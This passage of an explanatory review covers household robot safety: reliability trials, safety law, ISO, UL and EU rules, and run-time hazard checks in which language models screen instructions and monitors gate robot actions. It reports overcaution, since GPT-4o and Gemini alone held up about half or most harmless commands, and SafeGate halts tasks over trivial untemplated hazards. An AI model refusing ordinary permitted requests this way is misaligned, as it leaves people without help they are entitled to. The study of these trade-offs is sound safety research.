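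By the end of the trial, the robots would probably be running different software. An update to the model that interprets instructions may change how the robot responds to any instruction, so hours collected before the update may no longer count. If the manufacturer updates the model every three months, a thousand robots complete 730,000 hours on each version. With no failures, that supports a claim of less than one dangerous failure in about 240,000 hours, which is 41 times weaker than the target. The manufacturer could keep some of the old evidence if it showed that an update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, for example the behaviour of a separate controller that limits force.

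A million robots would complete a 30-million-hour trial in under four days, but the families who bought them would be the test subjects. The calculation assumes that the trial resembles later use. A four-day trial in August would include no Christmas candles and few of the requests that a household makes once a year. Someone also has to recognise each failure. A hospital might record that a toddler choked on a grape without anyone mentioning that a robot had served it.

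Harper and Caleb-Solly cite a 1991 paper by Butler and Finelli on this long-standing problem, and say that practical tests usually fall several orders of magnitude short of demonstrating the reliability that regulators require. Simulation provides more test hours, but when an accident never appears in a simulator, engineers can't tell whether the accident is rare or the simulator can't produce it.

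### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

British law offers a way to argue for safety without a numerical target. Many duties under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 require an organisation to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". A measure generally counts as reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. The Act mainly concerns work, so consumer law would govern most sales to families. Harper and Caleb-Solly still use the Act's reasoning as a model for the safety cases of autonomous systems.

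In their account, a developer can defend itself by showing that the harm was unforeseeable, that further measures were not reasonably practicable, or that the harm lay outside the scope of its undertaking. The evidence has to be objective, so it isn't enough for the developer to say that its engineers were experienced and worked hard. If a competent safety engineer could plausibly have identified the hazard, the developer should have done so too.

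Suppose a robot advertised as able to do anything its owner asks gives a child with a nut allergy a peanut biscuit because her grandfather requested it. The manufacturer would have a weak defence in saying that it did not foresee this particular request, because serving food is an obvious household task and a competent engineer who considered it would think of allergies. The advertisement weakens the defence further, because it invited the grandfather to ask for whatever he liked. Public accident records also make it hard to call common kinds of household injury unforeseeable. The defence might succeed for a more unusual hazard, such as a reaction between two new cleaning products that neither maker had warned about.

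The manufacturer has a better argument that doing more was not reasonably practicable. No firm could analyse trillions of pairs of instructions, and a court would be unlikely to expect it. But the child's family would need to identify only one affordable measure that would have helped. For example, before it first served food, the robot could have asked whether anyone in the house had an allergy. If a competitor's robot already did so, the manufacturer would struggle to claim that there was no better practicable means.

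It could also have sold a robot that did not serve food. That would have removed the hazard, but both the firm and its buyers would have lost something. An owner who can't use her hands may need a robot that feeds her, and a fair comparison has to include her loss.

A manufacturer can most easily argue that a harm was outside the scope of its undertaking when the machine has a narrow job. If someone used a robot waiter to lift a toddler out of a bath, its maker could argue that the robot was designed only to carry drinks in lidded cups. A maker that promises its robot will do "anything" loses most of that protection. Its handbook could exclude serving food to people with allergies, but that would contradict the advertisement, and using the robot to serve them anyway would be reasonably foreseeable misuse. Harper and Caleb-Solly similarly warn that in an unbounded environment, a developer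 may be unable to show that any cause of harm is outside its scope, or that it could not practicably have done more to identify hazards.

### Reasonable foresight instead of completeness

A manufacturer's lawyer could reply that this sets the standard too high. Harper and Caleb-Solly say that a safety case must demonstrate exhaustive coverage of potential hazards, but even a competent engineer cannot foresee every hazard. Kitchen knives and cars are sold even though nobody has a complete list of the ways they can hurt someone. The studies of missed hazards support the lawyer's point, since a standard that experienced teams regularly fail to meet is a poor definition of reasonable care.

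On this view, the manufacturer should claim less and support its claims better. It could state which tasks it has analysed, publish the categories of hazard it considered, and have two independent teams compare their lists of hazards. If both teams missed a hazard, that would be some evidence, though not conclusive, that a competent engineer would not have foreseen it. The hospital teams, for example, overlooked omitted doses, which few judges would call unforeseeable.

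The law doesn't require a perfect list of hazards, but a manufacturer can meet its legal duty and still sell a dangerous product. Harper and Caleb-Solly acknowledge that a risk may remain unacceptable after a developer has reduced it as far as practicable, and they leave legislators to decide where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risk lies.

The comparison with a knife also leaves out the user's supervision. A knife maker can expect the cook to look at what she is cutting, but the owner of a household robot may be at work when it carries out her request, so the manufacturer can't count on her to notice a danger that its engineers missed. The engineers may be unable to predict the request, but they can easily foresee that some owner will ask for something they never analysed. A competent engineer would therefore be expected to decide in advance what the robot should do when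 that happens, even if that is to refuse.

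## Standards and product limits for robots outside the factory

ISO 10218 excludes household robots, but since 2014 their makers have been able to use another standard, ISO 13482. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) sets safety requirements for personal care robots, meaning non-medical robots that directly improve people's quality of life. It names three types:

- **Mobile servant robots** travel around and serve people, for example by handling objects or giving information.
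- **Physical assistant robots** add to a person's own abilities, like a powered walking aid or a wearable suit.
- **Person carrier robots** take people to a destination.

Under the standard, a robot that brings coffee to the owner's daughter is a mobile servant robot. The standard replaces the factory fence with a safeguarded space that can move with the robot and so suits a home better. When the robot detects a person inside that space, it must slow down, change course, limit its force or stop.

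### A hazard list that ISO calls incomplete

ISO 13482 groups its protective measures under fifteen headings, including battery charging, the robot's shape, its motion, navigation errors and people's failure to notice the robot. An annex lists typical hazards in more detail. Dogramadzi and colleagues, who helped draft the standard, explain that such lists let assessors certify a baseline level of safety.

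ISO warns that the list isn't complete. For each design, the manufacturer must still identify hazards from its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO draws particular attention to eight matters, several of which are relevant to homes, including differences in users' knowledge and physical condition, animals that jump in front of the robot, unexpected floor surfaces, and uncertainty in the robot's decisions.

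The 2014 edition uses the term "safety-related object" for any human, domestic animal or property to be protected from harm, so scalding a pet cat can count as harm. Which animals and property qualify depends on the robot's intended use.

One of the eight matters is uncertainty about the "safety-related objects" that a mobile servant robot will handle. ISO defines these as things that need protection, such as a vase the robot might drop. It has a separate term for dangerous objects, but that term covers only those that cause harm by touching or colliding with the robot. A cup of hot coffee that the robot hands to a toddler fits neither definition. The general duty to identify hazards still applies to the cup, but an analyst working through the eight matters could miss it.

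The standard covers household robots but still depends on a declared list of uses. It defines a robot as a machine that performs "intended tasks", and whether a risk is acceptable under the standard depends on the application and the intended use.

### When is an autonomous decision wrong?

ISO 13482 has a clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and actions, and BSI, the British standards body, includes these hazards in its consumer guide to personal care robots. A companion report, ISO/TR 23482-1, describes test methods, which according to BSI include tests for the reliability of autonomous decisions.

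Suppose a robot has to fetch a particular medicine box from a set of ten. An engineer can run the task a thousand times in different lighting and count how often the robot picks the wrong box, because the task has a right answer.

A robot told to hand an open cup of hot coffee to a two-year-old girl can pick the right cup and the right girl and still make the wrong decision by handing it over. An engineer needs an answer key that takes her age into account to mark that decision as wrong. Engineers can write a key for this instruction, or for a few hundred others, but the test covers only the instructions in the key.

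A second companion report explains how autonomy affects a risk assessment. ISO's *Robotics* includes worked examples for high-risk and low-risk mobile servant robots. These examples show how to proceed once there is an application to analyse.

### The second edition of ISO 13482

National standards bodies voted on a draft of the second edition between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, according to its catalogue entry for *Robotics*, but still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. The 2014 edition, which ISO last confirmed in 2020, therefore remained current.

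ISO's draft *Robotics* (2024) covers service robots in personal and professional use. It drops person carriers and adds clauses on cyber security, data privacy and robots that ride in lifts. It also deals with unauthorised use and with robots that take commands from more than one device, which should help determine who may instruct a household robot. Its scope is now limited primarily to human safety and no longer mentions domestic animals or property.

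The draft excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers, which have their own standards. But it applies to robots with "multiple intended uses" if at least one of those uses falls within its scope, so it would cover a robot that vacuums the floor and also fetches drinks. This is the closest the draft comes to covering a general-purpose robot, but the manufacturer still has to state what those uses are.

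IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, argues that the revision lacks limits, test methods and enforcement mechanisms suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. This criticism would be too strong if applied to the whole document, because the 2024 draft has sections on verification throughout, a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform, and an example of a braking test. It is more persuasive when applied to the draft's treatment of behaviour, because a braking test can't show whether the robot should have offered someone a cup.

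The 2014 edition also gave no figures for contact with vulnerable people. ISO said at the time that no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits existed for pain or injury from impacts, and that future editions might add figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

### Robots that balance and robots in shops

Many of the robots that companies propose for homes walk on two legs and can fall over when their power fails. The committee draft of ISO's standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics*), covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028.

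The new standard won't cover humanoids in homes. It applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and ISO refers makers of household robots to ISO 13482. Even within the factory, it covers only robots "used as intended" and specified kinds of foreseeable misuse. Its work on falls could still help makers of household humanoids, because a robot can fall on someone during any task.

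UL 3300, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2024), is the American and Canadian standard for the five kinds of robot in its title. *Accounting for the Safety of People with Disabilities in Human-Robot Interactions* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2025) describes it as covering robots that consumers use or come close to, such as those working in restaurants, grocery shops and banks. The standard also includes considerations for "vulnerable persons", who are at greater risk of harm.

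A task group set the scope of UL 3300 by going through a list of potential robots and deciding whether the standard would cover each one. It finished the list at a two-day meeting recorded in *CPSC Staff Meeting Log* (Dayal, 2021). Dayal attended for the American consumer safety regulator.

UL 3300 covers only a product's robotic function. UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025) explains that it supplements the standards for the product's other functions. If a company builds a robotic drinks dispenser on wheels, its engineers can apply a standard for drinks dispensers and use UL 3300 for the robotic function. A general-purpose household robot has no other fixed function. It may be asked to make drinks or iron shirts with the family's own kettle and iron, so its maker can't tell which other standards to apply.

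In UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*, the central requirement is that a robot cause no danger in normal use, normal operating conditions or foreseeable misuse, so someone must again describe normal use.

Another standard, EN IEC 62849, tests the navigation, obstacle avoidance and energy consumption of household robots up to 1.75 metres tall. iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026) states that it measures performance and sets no safety requirements, but buyers could easily mistake it for a safety certificate.

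### The Machinery Regulation and the "defined task"

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex that matches its clauses to the regulation's essential requirements, so manufacturers can use the standard to help show compliance.

The regulation has rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and someone must be able to correct the machine at any time. If a machine-learning system evolves and performs a safety function, an independent body must take part in its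 assessment, so the manufacturer can't approve it alone.

The rule about a defined task could limit household robots strictly or hardly at all, depending on how broadly the manufacturer defines the task. If the task is folding laundry and loading the dishwasher, a robot that starts making coffee has broken the rule. A task defined as "household chores" covers almost any request in a home.

It is also unclear how many household robots these rules will cover. A robot whose software stays fixed after sale may not count as self-evolving, even though its owner can ask for things its designers never considered. The regulation excludes certain household appliances that are subject to EU electrical or radio equipment law, and lawyers could disagree about whether a humanoid robot is one of them.

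### Declaring where a system may operate

Developers of driverless cars faced a similar problem, since nobody can list every situation on a public road. Part of their answer is to declare the conditions in which a system may operate, called its operational design domain. A manufacturer might limit its system to motorways in daylight, below 100 km/h and without snow. Engineers then analyse and test the car under those conditions. When the car leaves them, it must hand over to its driver or stop safely.

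ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), a framework for testing automated driving, assesses whether a car is free from unreasonable risk within its intended domain, limited-access highways. A car there may still encounter debris such as a mattress, but it should rarely encounter a cyclist or a child on a scooter.

Limiting the conditions doesn't make everything inside them safe. ISO 21448 deals with accidents in which all the equipment works but the intended function isn't good enough, such as when a camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It sorts scenarios in two ways, by whether engineers know about them and by whether they are hazardous. Applied to the robot with the coffee, the result might look like this:

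| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Taking a closed travel mug to a sixteen-year-old | Ordinary requests that nobody has examined |
| **Hazardous** | Handing an open cup of hot coffee to a toddler | Requests whose danger nobody on the team has noticed |

Engineers reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use. They reduce the unknown ones by looking for surprises in simulation and on the road, so that each surprise becomes a known scenario they can deal with. ISO (2022) also requires them to evaluate the remaining risk before release and adds a clause on monitoring the function once customers are using it.

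Continuing to look for hazards suits household robots better than treating the hazard list as finished. A manufacturer could run trials in volunteers' homes, record unexpected events and keep looking for more after the robots are sold. This would be difficult because any one such event would occur rarely.

Suppose there are 500 kinds of hazardous request that the engineers haven't thought of, and each arises once in 10,000 years of use in a single home. A one-year trial in 1,000 homes has a 9.5 per cent chance of revealing any particular kind, so it should reveal about 48 of the 500. If the manufacturer fixes those and sells a million robots, the 452 kinds that the trial missed will arise about 45,000 times a year, though many of those requests would end without an injury.

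The same calculation applies to rare events on roads, but a car's job stays the same while its engineers look for unexpected situations. The safety strategy in the draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, begins by defining the driving feature. In the University of York's guidance for autonomous systems in general, engineers define the system's capabilities, operating domain and operating scenarios before they look for hazardous scenarios. Both methods allow for an unpredictable world, but they start by describing what the machine is for.

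### Can a domain contain instructions?

A manufacturer could try to declare a domain for instructions, such as "nothing above 45°C, nothing heavier than 2 kg and nothing with a blade", much as a driving domain might be "no snow and nothing above 100 km/h". A thermometer and a force sensor in the gripper could check the first two limits, and the robot could refuse any object that exceeds them.

Such a domain would exclude the hot coffee but still include a button battery, which is cool, light and blunt, and can kill a toddler who swallows it. If a father says "give him that shiny thing he's pointing at", the robot could hand over the battery while staying within its declared domain.

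Engineers can partly avoid this problem on roads because many driving conditions vary by degrees. If a car brakes safely in light rain and in heavy rain, it will probably do so in moderate rain, and engineers can test a few values in between to check. Instructions don't vary so smoothly. "Put the baby's bottle in the bath" and "put the baby in the bath" have almost the same wording, but many successful tests of the first don't show that a robot can carry out the second safely.

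*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, describes how a physical skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task or the surroundings change. For example, a robot can recognise a new cup without knowing how to grip it. Evidence from one chore may therefore support few conclusions about another, even when the two look similar.

The manufacturer could instead declare a list of chores, such as folding laundry, watering plants and carrying parcels in from the front door. Analysts could then apply HAZOP, STPA and an environmental survey to each one. This makes the set of tasks bounded again, although visitors and pets will still come and go.

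The robot must then tell whether a request is on the list. This is easy if the owner chooses from a menu on a screen, but if the owner speaks freely, software has to match the sentence to a chore, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 100,000 robots each receive 20 instructions a day and one instruction in 20 falls outside the list. Software that catches 99 per cent of those would still let 1,000 through every day. Most would be harmless, and a robot limited to the movements of its approved chores couldn't carry out some of the others. But a robot approved to water plants could still pour water on a plug socket behind them if it aims its can wherever the owner points.

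### What each exclusion costs

The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids for 2025 and reports that most current applications are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. This is a trade body's summary of the whole market and doesn't describe any one maker's rules for home use. It suggests, though, that a manufacturer selling a household robot now would have practical reasons to limit it, apart from any concern about hazard analysis.

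Five limits are obvious candidates:

| Limit | What analysts gain | What the owner loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hot | They can rule out burns from objects the robot carries | Tea, cooked meals and ironing | The robot runs a scalding bath |
| Nothing heavy | They know the greatest load when they calculate contact forces and balance | Shopping bags and full laundry baskets | A light toy left on the stairs trips someone |
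| Nothing sharp | The contact limits for padded parts remain valid | Chopped vegetables and a fully loaded dishwasher | A drinking glass breaks in the gripper |
| No children nearby | They can assume that people understand warnings and can move away | Use in most family homes during the day | A grandchild visits |
| A remote operator watches | A trained person can stop the robot | Privacy, and help when no operator is free | The operator doesn't know about a nut allergy |

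The value of a limit depends partly on how the manufacturer applies it. A robot that can't lift more than 2 kg will stay within that limit whatever the owner asks for. A handbook warning not to request hot drinks offers much weaker protection, because someone who buys a robot to fetch things will predictably ask it for tea.

A remote operator comes closest to restoring the supervision a factory provides, but paying one person to watch one robot costs about as much as paying that person to do the chores. If each operator watches ten robots, the cost per robot falls, but nine of them are unwatched at any given moment. The operator also depends on the robot's cameras, which may not show that the tea in a plain mug has just boiled.

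The limits on hot, heavy and sharp objects would prevent many injuries and are easy to explain to a buyer, but they do little about falls, poisoning, choking or drowning. To address these, a manufacturer would have to extend the limits to medicines, cleaning products, small objects, open water and anything left on the floor. With those limits, the robot could still fold towels but could do very little in a kitchen or bathroom.

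An exclusion such as "anything except hot, heavy or sharp objects" also leaves more permitted requests than anyone could analyse. A list of twelve permitted chores is finite, but buyers may reasonably expect a robot with two arms and a language model to do more.

Limits on what a robot may do most disadvantage people who can't do the excluded tasks themselves. A man whose hands shake too much to lift a kettle may want a robot mainly to make tea, but the shaking also makes a hot drink more dangerous for him. ISO 13482 describes personal care robots as serving intended users "irrespective of age or capability", but a manufacturer could simplify its hazard analysis by leaving him out of the intended users.

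A manufacturer could start with twelve chores and add more as its analysts finish them, much as a driverless car company adds new roads. The thirteenth could be making tea, with a lidded cup, a temperature limit and a check on who is receiving it. The robot would become more useful, and each chore would still be analysed in advance. At the MIRAS analyst's pace, a small team could add several hundred chores a year, provided that each new skill also passed its physical tests. But the owner would have to wait for any chore the team hadn't reached, and the robot would be limited to a long list of chores instead of accepting open instructions.

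## Hazard analysis carried out for each instruction at run time

If a household robot accepts requests that its maker never analysed, the hazards have to be identified after the owner gives the instruction. Dogramadzi and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the robot should do this itself. It would have to notice new features of its surroundings, investigate them, judge whether it could deal with them safely, and develop new safety functions for them. The researchers also suggested storing the guide words of their environmental survey in the robot's software, so that the robot would extend its designers' analysis.

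This was a plan for future research, and the team had no robot that could carry it out. Language models have since made part of it practical, because a model can list ways hot coffee might hurt a child even if no engineer has written a rule about coffee. It is less clear how far anyone should rely on the list.

### Twelve cells for a cup of coffee

SafeGate, the system that Obi and colleagues built, checks each instruction before the robot plans any movement. A language model looks for hazards at three levels, using the instruction, the scene, the robot's capabilities and a profile of the person the robot will serve. The task level considers only the instruction. The second level adds the surroundings, and the third adds the person's profile.

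At each level, the model considers four categories of hazard, which Obi and colleagues adapted from ISO 13482 and ISO 12100. Physical hazards can injure people or damage objects. Psychological hazards include fear and loss of privacy. Operational hazards arise when a task exceeds what the robot can safely do, and consequential hazards are dangers that the finished task leaves behind. Three levels and four categories give 12 cells. For "Bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the model might fill them in like this:

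| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Hot liquid can scald | None found | A full cup is hard to carry level | Somebody may knock over a cup left standing |
| **Environment** | A loose rug could cause a spill | The robot enters a bedroom unannounced | The camera can't see whether the cup has a lid | The only free table is low |
| **Person** | A small child may tip the cup over herself | A large robot may frighten her | The robot may confuse two sisters | She may carry the cup to her baby brother |

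For each hazard, the model records how severe it is, whether the robot could prevent it, and how certain the model is. It also lists missing information and marks which of it is critical to the decision. Its instructions require it to flag unknown facts about the person instead of assuming they are harmless. If the profile doesn't give the daughter's age, the model should list her age as a critical unknown.

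Like the Bristol team's guide words, the 12 cells direct attention to broad categories and leave the content open. If the coffee contains hazelnut milk, the model can add a nut allergy to the table even though no engineer provided a column for allergies. But the cell for physical hazards to the person doesn't mention allergies, so the entry depends on the model identifying the risk on its own.

### Authorise, ask or reject

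Software then tries to match each hazard to a template from a human-written library. A template for scalds might have blanks for a person, a container and a liquid, along with conditions that would prevent the injury. The software fills the blanks with the daughter, the cup and the coffee. Obi and colleagues wrote the first set of templates, based on ISO 13482.

A fixed procedure then makes the decision, without any further judgement by the language model. It goes through these rules in order and stops at the first one that applies:

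1. Reject the instruction if a matched hazard is severe and the robot can't prevent it.
2. Ask the user if a matched hazard is severe and the model doesn't know whether the robot can prevent it.
3. Defer the task if any hazard has no template.
4. Ask the user if critical information is missing.
5. Ask the user if the model is uncertain about a hazard of critical severity.
6. Otherwise, authorise the task.

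Suppose every hazard in the hazard table for the coffee task has a template, but the daughter's age is unknown. The fourth rule applies, so the robot asks the parent how old she is, and the model repeats its analysis with the answer. If she is sixteen, the robot can probably go ahead. If she is two, the model may rate the scald as severe and impossible to prevent, in which case the robot rejects the task under the first rule.

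The system applies the third rule before the fourth. If the library has a template for scalds but none for frightening a child, the system asks the user to add a template for fright before it asks about the daughter's age. The third rule does not consider severity, so any hazard without a template stops the task, even a trivial one. A model that identifies more kinds of hazard may therefore stop the robot more often, at least until the library has grown.

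If the model misses a hazard and lists no other hazards or unknowns, none of the first five rules can apply, and the procedure authorises the task. Obi and colleagues criticise earlier systems for catching only what an engineer thought to check. SafeGate reduces that problem by using a model to identify hazards, but its fixed rules cannot detect any that the model misses.

Asking the user for a template is also difficult in practice. A template needs formal conditions that software can check, and it becomes part of the robot's protection against that hazard from then on. A safety engineer could write one in an afternoon, but a parent busy with a toddler is more likely to avoid the question or approve whatever wording the system offers.

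### The contract for an authorised task

When SafeGate authorises a task, it combines the conditions from all the matching templates into what Obi and colleagues call a task safety contract. The contract has three kinds of condition:

- **Invariants** must hold throughout the task. The cup might have to stay upright, for example, and out of reach of small children.
- **Guards** must hold before a particular action. Before the robot opens its gripper, the daughter might need to have both hands round the cup.
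- **Abort conditions** stop the robot if they ever become true, such as a small child coming within a metre of an open cup.

The robot's planner receives these conditions and writes a plan. Before the robot moves, a program steps through the plan one action at a time, tracking where the robot and the objects would be, what is hot or sharp, how close people are, and which doors are open. If the plan has the robot rest the cup on a low table on the way, the program detects a broken invariant. The planner then has a limited number of attempts to repair the plan. If they all fail, SafeGate rejects the task after all.

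While the robot works, a monitor rechecks guards before each action, invariants after each action, and abort conditions at both points. If "drive to the bedroom" counts as one action, a child could run into the robot's path between two checks, so the robot still needs ordinary collision sensors.

After any violation, the monitor halts the robot and blocks all further actions, so the planner cannot override a safety decision. But if the robot halts with the hot coffee within a toddler's reach, the monitor also blocks it from moving the cup away.

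### Tests on 230 commands

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate's decision stage on 230 commands for robots that handle objects, move around or assist people. Experts had labelled each command as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. SafeGate used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model. The comparison included GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own, each given a single prompt to make a decision, and SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands against constraints and can't ask for clarification.

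| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Not possible |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Not possible |

The most informative comparison is between SafeGate and GPT-4o alone, because both use the same model. Adding the matrix, templates and rules raised the share of safe commands that the system accepted from about half to more than nine in ten. If a family gave its robot 20 harmless instructions a day, GPT-4o alone would hold up nearly ten of them, while SafeGate would hold up one or two, which people might tolerate.

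The unsafe commands were a weaker test of the design. Both language models rejected or deferred all 100 without help, so the commands were too easy to show whether SafeGate's structure finds hazards that a plain model would miss. Even with no errors in 100 commands, the true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

SafeGate's results on ambiguous commands are more worrying. Obi and colleagues treat asking for more information as the correct response to such commands, such as a request to take a bottle from the fridge to a person in the bedroom, with no indication of what the bottle contains. SafeGate made a decision on more than 70 per cent of the ambiguous commands without asking. They say that it authorises those it can resolve by reasoning, but they don't report how many it accepted or whether those decisions were right. The coffee instruction is ambiguous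 while the robot doesn't know the daughter's age, so a household robot would depend heavily on how the system handles ambiguous commands.

A second test used 30 hazardous tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household scenes. In ten tasks, harmless elements combined to create a danger, ten lacked critical information, and ten left a danger behind after the robot had finished. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. SELP authorised all ten tasks with missing information because it takes its constraints from the wording of the command, and these commands contained nothing forbidden.

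Every task in the simulator was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would also have scored full marks. SafeGate's results on the 230 commands show that it doesn't refuse everything, but they don't explain why it handled missing information so much better in the simulator than in the benchmark.

Obi and colleagues also ran the whole system on a physical robot. They report that the templates helped detect and prevent unsafe commands, that the system requested new templates when it encountered unfamiliar hazards, and that the monitor was useful. They give no rates for these trials, so the contracts and the monitor, which matter most once the robot is moving, have the least supporting evidence.

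### Preparing for danger in advance

SafeGate's check can be slow because the robot stands still while the model runs. A robot that is already moving needs a faster check. At the walking speed that factory standards assume, 1.6 m/s, a person covers more than four metres in the 2.7 seconds that OpenAI's o4-mini took on average to judge whether a described scene was safe.

That figure comes from *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system called FORTRESS. The system does its slow reasoning before any alarm and saves the results. While the robot is working normally, one model identifies places in the scene where the robot could retreat, and another lists perhaps ten possible failures, such as "near human" or "high temperature". When a separate monitor raises an alarm, the robot plans a route to one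 of the retreats and avoids any place that resembles a listed danger.

FORTRESS measures resemblance with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between a scene and a danger is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors, so a distance of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction.

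The system sets a threshold for each danger using descriptions of scenes that the robot has already handled safely. Suppose there are 1,000 such scenes and the engineers accept false alarms on 5 per cent of them. The system then sets the threshold for "worker injury" at the distance from that danger that at least 950 of the safe scenes equal or exceed. The robot treats any new scene closer than this as dangerous. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, this method distinguished a ladder from a person standing on a ladder, though the robot's safe examples contained no such accident.

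The check took 0.011 seconds on a small drone computer, enough time for a person to walk about 2 cm. Planning the route took another 1.28 seconds, enough time to walk about two metres. FORTRESS is therefore fast enough to choose a safe retreat but can't replace an emergency stop.

In the construction room, the best version recognised 82 per cent of dangerous scenes and 98 per cent of safe ones. When Ganai and colleagues simply asked o4-mini about each scene, it recognised every dangerous one but raised false alarms on 30 per cent of the safe ones. The results depended heavily on the embedding model. One model that recognised 97 per cent of dangerous scenes in a synthetic test for boats recognised only 59 per cent in the construction room. A robot maker couldn't assume a model that worked well in one setting would work in a kitchen.

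Ganai and colleagues also varied the number of dangers on the list from 1 to 50, using synthetic descriptions of what a drone might see. Longer lists generally improved the results, and with two of the embedding models, lists written by language models worked better than lists written by people. This supports the idea that a model can anticipate hazards for a setting it knows from text. In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe plan for landing on a roof more than 90 per cent of the time. One rival system planned landings beside a fire engine or among people at a rooftop party. Another treated every object as something to avoid, so it often found nowhere to land.

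These tests involved drones, boats, vehicles and a walking robot, and the dangers were mainly places to avoid. In the coffee instruction, the dangerous place is the destination. A model might well list "hot liquid near child" before the robot sets out, but FORTRESS uses its list only after the monitor raises an alarm, and a smooth delivery to a calm toddler may never trigger one. Engineers also have to write the general retreat strategies beforehand. "Land on an empty roof" covers most of a drone's emergencies, but a household robot would need different retreats for a hot cup, a running bath and a person leaning on its arm.

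### Separate checks on plans and movements

SafeGate checks a robot's planned actions, while a separation monitor in a factory checks how close the robot is to people. Kim and colleagues argue that a robot in the open world needs both kinds of check, as separate modules outside the model that controls it. A filter on movements misses dangers that depend on context, and a language model that can account for context is too slow to prevent a collision.

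One proposed design has two gates. A decision gate examines each plan before the robot starts and can reject it or ask the user a question. An action gate examines each movement command just before it reaches the motors and can slow the robot, change its path or stop it. No command may bypass the gates.

To show why the gates have to work together, Kim and colleagues describe a robot that is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child runs into its path. A decision gate with a simple rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing still, holding the pan. In their design, the monitoring software defines a zone around the child that the robot must not enter, and the action gate enforces it. The zone's radius might be 1 m for a hot pan, or 0.3 m if the only danger were a bump. The robot slows down, goes round the child and puts the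 pan down further away.

This is a better answer than SafeGate's permanent halt, but it is only a proposal, and Kim and colleagues report no experiment with the pan. The action gate can enforce the wider zone only if the software has recognised both the hot pan and the child. If the software classifies the hot pan as cold, the robot will keep only 0.3 m away from the child.

They acknowledge two other weaknesses. Using a large model in the decision gate adds delay, so the action gate may have to apply cautious limits while it waits. A model that checks another model may also make the same mistakes, because developers often train their models on overlapping data and evaluate them in similar ways.

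### Language models as hazard analysts

Engineers have also started using language models for ordinary hazard analysis, before a product goes on sale. Their trials are useful evidence about run-time analysis because they compare a model's work with that of specialists. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64 per cent of a model's responses. Qi and colleagues had four leading models carry out HAZOP studies, and only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios made sense. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed in an STPA study.

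All three figures measure the quality of what the models proposed, and newer models may do better. A household robot's safety depends more on the hazards the model misses. A nonsensical hazard leads to an unnecessary question, but if the list omits a real hazard, the robot may carry out the instruction.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of more recent models. It uses 3,000 cases from real car projects in which certified safety engineers had analysed what could happen if a car accelerated or applied torque without being told to. The cases varied the road, weather, speeds and people nearby. Nine models had to describe the hazardous event, identify who was at risk, and then rate the risk according to the car industry's standard.

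Most of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. None scored above 0.2 for explaining how the hazardous event would come about in the given situation, often because they left out an important detail. The most accurate model got 53 per cent of the final risk levels right. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 0.261 out of 1, on a second measure that gives rare risk levels as much weight as common ones.

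The models were especially poor at judging controllability, meaning whether the people involved could still avoid the harm. The sixteen-year-old and the toddler with the hot coffee differ in this respect. The models gave no safety level in 14.9 per cent of the cases to which engineers had given one. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, that share rose to 41 per cent.

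SafeGate's rules depend on such ratings. If the model identifies the scald but rates it as minor, the first two rules don't apply to it, and the system may authorise the task. The comparison isn't exact, since Wu and colleagues studied a single malfunction in cars, and the engineers' ratings are also judgements. Two engineers reviewing the cases agreed about 90 per cent of the time before a third settled their differences. But even with three worked examples for each case, the models' ratings differed from the engineers' much more than the engineers' ratings differed from each other.

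Siddique doubts that a test of this kind could determine how good a safety analyst is. In his example, a humanoid robot's arm moves unexpectedly, and the severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not respond to a warning.

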